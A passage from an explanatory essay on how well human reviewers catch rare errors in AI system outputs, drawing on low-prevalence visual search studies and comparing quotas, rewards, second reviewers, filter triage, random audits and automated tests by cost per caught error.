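Correcting each person's probabilities separately raised individuals' miss rate to about 60%. Correcting the averages as well lowered the miss rate for the group of nine to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. That is a large improvement, but it required nine people per picture, and blast cells were far more common than errors from a good AI system.

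Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known examples. One contains extra errors, and the company uses it to give reviewers feedback. The other has the same share of errors as the real work and is used to measure the catch rate.

### Changing the question or the reward

A reviewer who must name the most suspicious item every time can't become reluctant to name one. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments on this method, called similarity search, with 125 adults in total. In every display, participants picked the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. The researchers found a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions and none with similarity search.

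The drawback is that people pick out a suspicious item in every display. Becker and colleagues point out that an airport queue would hardly move under this method. They describe an attempt to fix the problem by asking people, after they had picked an item, whether it really was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the answers to that second question.

A workable compromise might be a quota that requires the clerk to return the 20 most suspicious drafts in every 1,000. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who always flags 2% of drafts catches 44% of errors at a 1% error rate and 47% at 0.1%, because the quota keeps the cutoff from rising as errors become rarer. But at a 0.1% error rate, about 195 of every 200 flags would be false alarms. None of the experiments described here tested such a quota, and it wouldn't help if the clerk hadn't read the drafts.

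Employers can also reward people for finding rare errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for three targets under a time limit and earn points towards a £25 lottery. Rarity did less harm when the rarer targets earned more points than when all three earned the same, but it still influenced people's searches more than the points did. Earlier studies, most of which used a single target, gave mixed results on whether rewards help. As with other incentives for attention, employers can pay only for errors they know about.

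Misleading feedback can also raise the catch rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found more targets, but also raised more false alarms, when researchers told them they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly cleared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also reports a benefit from false feedback. An employer that lied to its reviewers about their mistakes could lose their trust, but planted errors can create the same impression honestly.

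### Getting people to look longer

Incomplete searches account for more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss, according to eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. The paper reports that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet did not make them search more thoroughly, and they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

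Kunar, Rich and Wolfe also found no benefit from splitting up the search, whether the second half of the items appeared in a separate area or among the first half. Extra time or a tidier layout may do little to help someone who expects to find nothing. A company that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds may therefore slow reviews down without improving them.

Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers filmed people as they searched. People found more of both the rare and the common targets when filmed, but the gap between the two detection rates didn't shrink. An employer would welcome that result because it wants more errors caught, though reviewers might object to being filmed.

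Other misses may happen because people are thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter sessions or more varied work might help, but this is a guess. Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, although the idea sounds promising.

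### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 84%. In practice, they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 75% instead of 84%, for twice the work of one reviewer.

When Wolfe and others had pairs of people search the same images, each pair missed about as many targets as the better searcher did alone. A later laboratory study with mammograms found that reading in pairs reduced misses significantly. Target difficulty might explain some of the disagreement. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss hard-to-see ones more consistently. A second look should therefore help most with errors that anyone would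 recognise once they noticed them.

How the company combines reviewers' answers also matters, because a majority vote will usually miss an error that most reviewers miss. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students judged blood cells without feedback. When 10% of the cells were blast cells, the average student missed 51% of the blast cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

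Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote catches 35% of errors. Returning a draft whenever at least one of them flags it catches 78%, but raises the false alarm rate to about 6%.

Dividing the work may be a better use of a second person. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind. One clerk could check only sums, and another only account numbers. Each would have less to look for, but nobody would be checking for other kinds of error.

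### Sending flagged cases to people

A company can change which outputs reviewers see instead of changing the reviewers. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers who read all of them catch 60 of the errors. The company then installs an automatic filter that flags 80 of the 100 errors and 320 correct outputs. The catch rates in this example are assumptions.

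| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one pile | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Flagged by the filter | 400 | 80 | 20% | 85% | 68 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 20 | 0.2% | 30% | 6 |

With the filter, reviewers catch 74 errors instead of 60. The assumed catch rates are somewhat cautious. If a reviewer has a d′ of 3, catches 60% of errors at a 1% error rate and adjusts fully to the error rate in each pile, signal detection theory predicts catch rates of 91% in the flagged pile and 39% in the rest, for a total of about 80 errors.

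If reviewers catch 85% of flagged errors and 30% of the rest, the filter must flag at least 55 of the 100 errors for the company to do better than before. If it flagged only 40, reviewers would catch 34 of those and 18 of the other 60, or 52 in total. The filter must also avoid flagging too many correct outputs. If it flagged 3,920 of them along with the 80 errors, only 2% of the flagged pile would be wrong, and reviewers would have little reason to expect an error there.

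The 20 errors that the filter misses are the hardest to catch. They account for 14 of the 26 errors that still get through, although they are a fifth of all the errors. Reviewers seldom see one, and they may take the missing flag as a sign that nothing is wrong, as they seemed to in the letter experiments. The filter may also have missed these errors because they are subtle. The real catch rate for them could be well below 30%.

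At two minutes per output, reviewers spend 13 hours on the flagged outputs and 320 hours on the rest. In those 320 hours they catch six errors, or about one every 53 hours. If the company stopped reviewing the unflagged outputs, it would still catch 68 errors, more than when people read everything.

Ranking the unflagged outputs by a second method can help reviewers find errors the filter missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares three ways of choosing which US food assistance cases staff should recheck. Staff could check discrepancies flagged by AI, search the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain errors, or do both, starting with the flags. The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, but the statistical model might still rank the case as risky.

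In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions began with payment errors of at least 6% of benefits. Flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone succeeded in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

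These figures also depend on assumed catch rates. The simulation gives staff a 50% chance of correcting the errors in each part of an unflagged case they check, however rare errors are there. Research on rare targets gives reason to doubt that the chance stays the same when errors are rare, so searching unflagged cases may be less useful than the simulation suggests.

### When reviewing everything costs too much

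Rarer errors make each catch more expensive, even if the catch rate doesn't fall. The review time per caught error is

minutes per output ÷ (error rate × catch rate).

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each output, catching one error takes an average of 44 minutes when 5% of outputs contain errors and the reviewer catches 90% of them. With a 0.1% error rate and a 40% catch rate, it takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. At $40 an hour, the labour cost assumed in the food assistance simulation, each caught error costs about $3,300. If the average error does less harm than that, the company loses money on the review.

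The next table compares this review with three alternatives for 10,000 outputs that contain ten errors. The assumptions behind the alternatives are illustrative. Half of the errors are in the riskiest 5% of outputs, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in that group. Auditors recognise every error in their sample. The automated tests find six errors and wrongly flag 50 correct outputs, and a person spends five minutes checking each flagged output.

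| Arrangement | Hours of work | Errors caught | Hours per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for two minutes each | 333 | 4 | 83 |
| Review the riskiest 5% for ten minutes each | 83 | 4 | 21 |
| Audit a random 5% for ten minutes each | 83 | 0.5 | 167 |
| Automated tests on everything | 5 | 6 | Under 1, plus the cost of building the tests |

Automated tests work well for errors that a rule can describe. Software can compare every account number with the supplier's records, and its catch rate doesn't fall after 5,000 correct numbers in a row. The tests won't find a kind of error that nobody thought to test for.

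A random audit is a poor way to stop individual errors, but it can show that the system has got worse. Suppose the company investigates whenever an audit of 500 outputs finds at least two errors. At a 0.1% error rate, about 9% of audits would lead to an investigation. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 1%, 96% would. A company that stops reviewing everything needs such a warning because its reviewers will no longer be there to notice a sudden run of mistakes.

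The company can also make errors easier to undo. In Lijo's model, the payments clerk's threshold for checking was a 0.5% chance of an error when a wrong payment took up 810 minutes. Suppose the company holds each payment for a day, and cancelling a wrong one takes 60 minutes in total. The threshold rises to 4 ÷ (60 − 10), or 8%, so the clerk wouldn't need to check drafts even at a 5% error rate. This works only if somebody, such as the supplier or the bank, notices the mistake within the day.

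Rare errors can be worth a full review if they are severe enough. Suppose one error in ten is severe, so 0.01% of outputs contain one. At a 40% catch rate, the company spends about 833 hours, or $33,000, for each severe error it catches. That is too much to spend to prevent a late payment, but well worth it to prevent a patient's death or a $900 million transfer to the wrong people.

Before paying for a full review, the company should check whether it can get the same protection for less. If only payments above $100,000 could do severe harm, and they make up 1% of the drafts, the clerk could spend 20 minutes on each of those and finish in a tenth of the time. Full review makes sense when an error could do severe and permanent harm, nobody can tell in advance which outputs might contain one, automated tests can't detect it, and reviewers can recognise it when they see it. Where the law requires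 human oversight, the company may be able to change how people oversee the system but not remove them.

Even then, a 40% catch rate lets six out of ten severe errors through. A hospital or bank in that position needs to raise the catch rate as well, or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the error.
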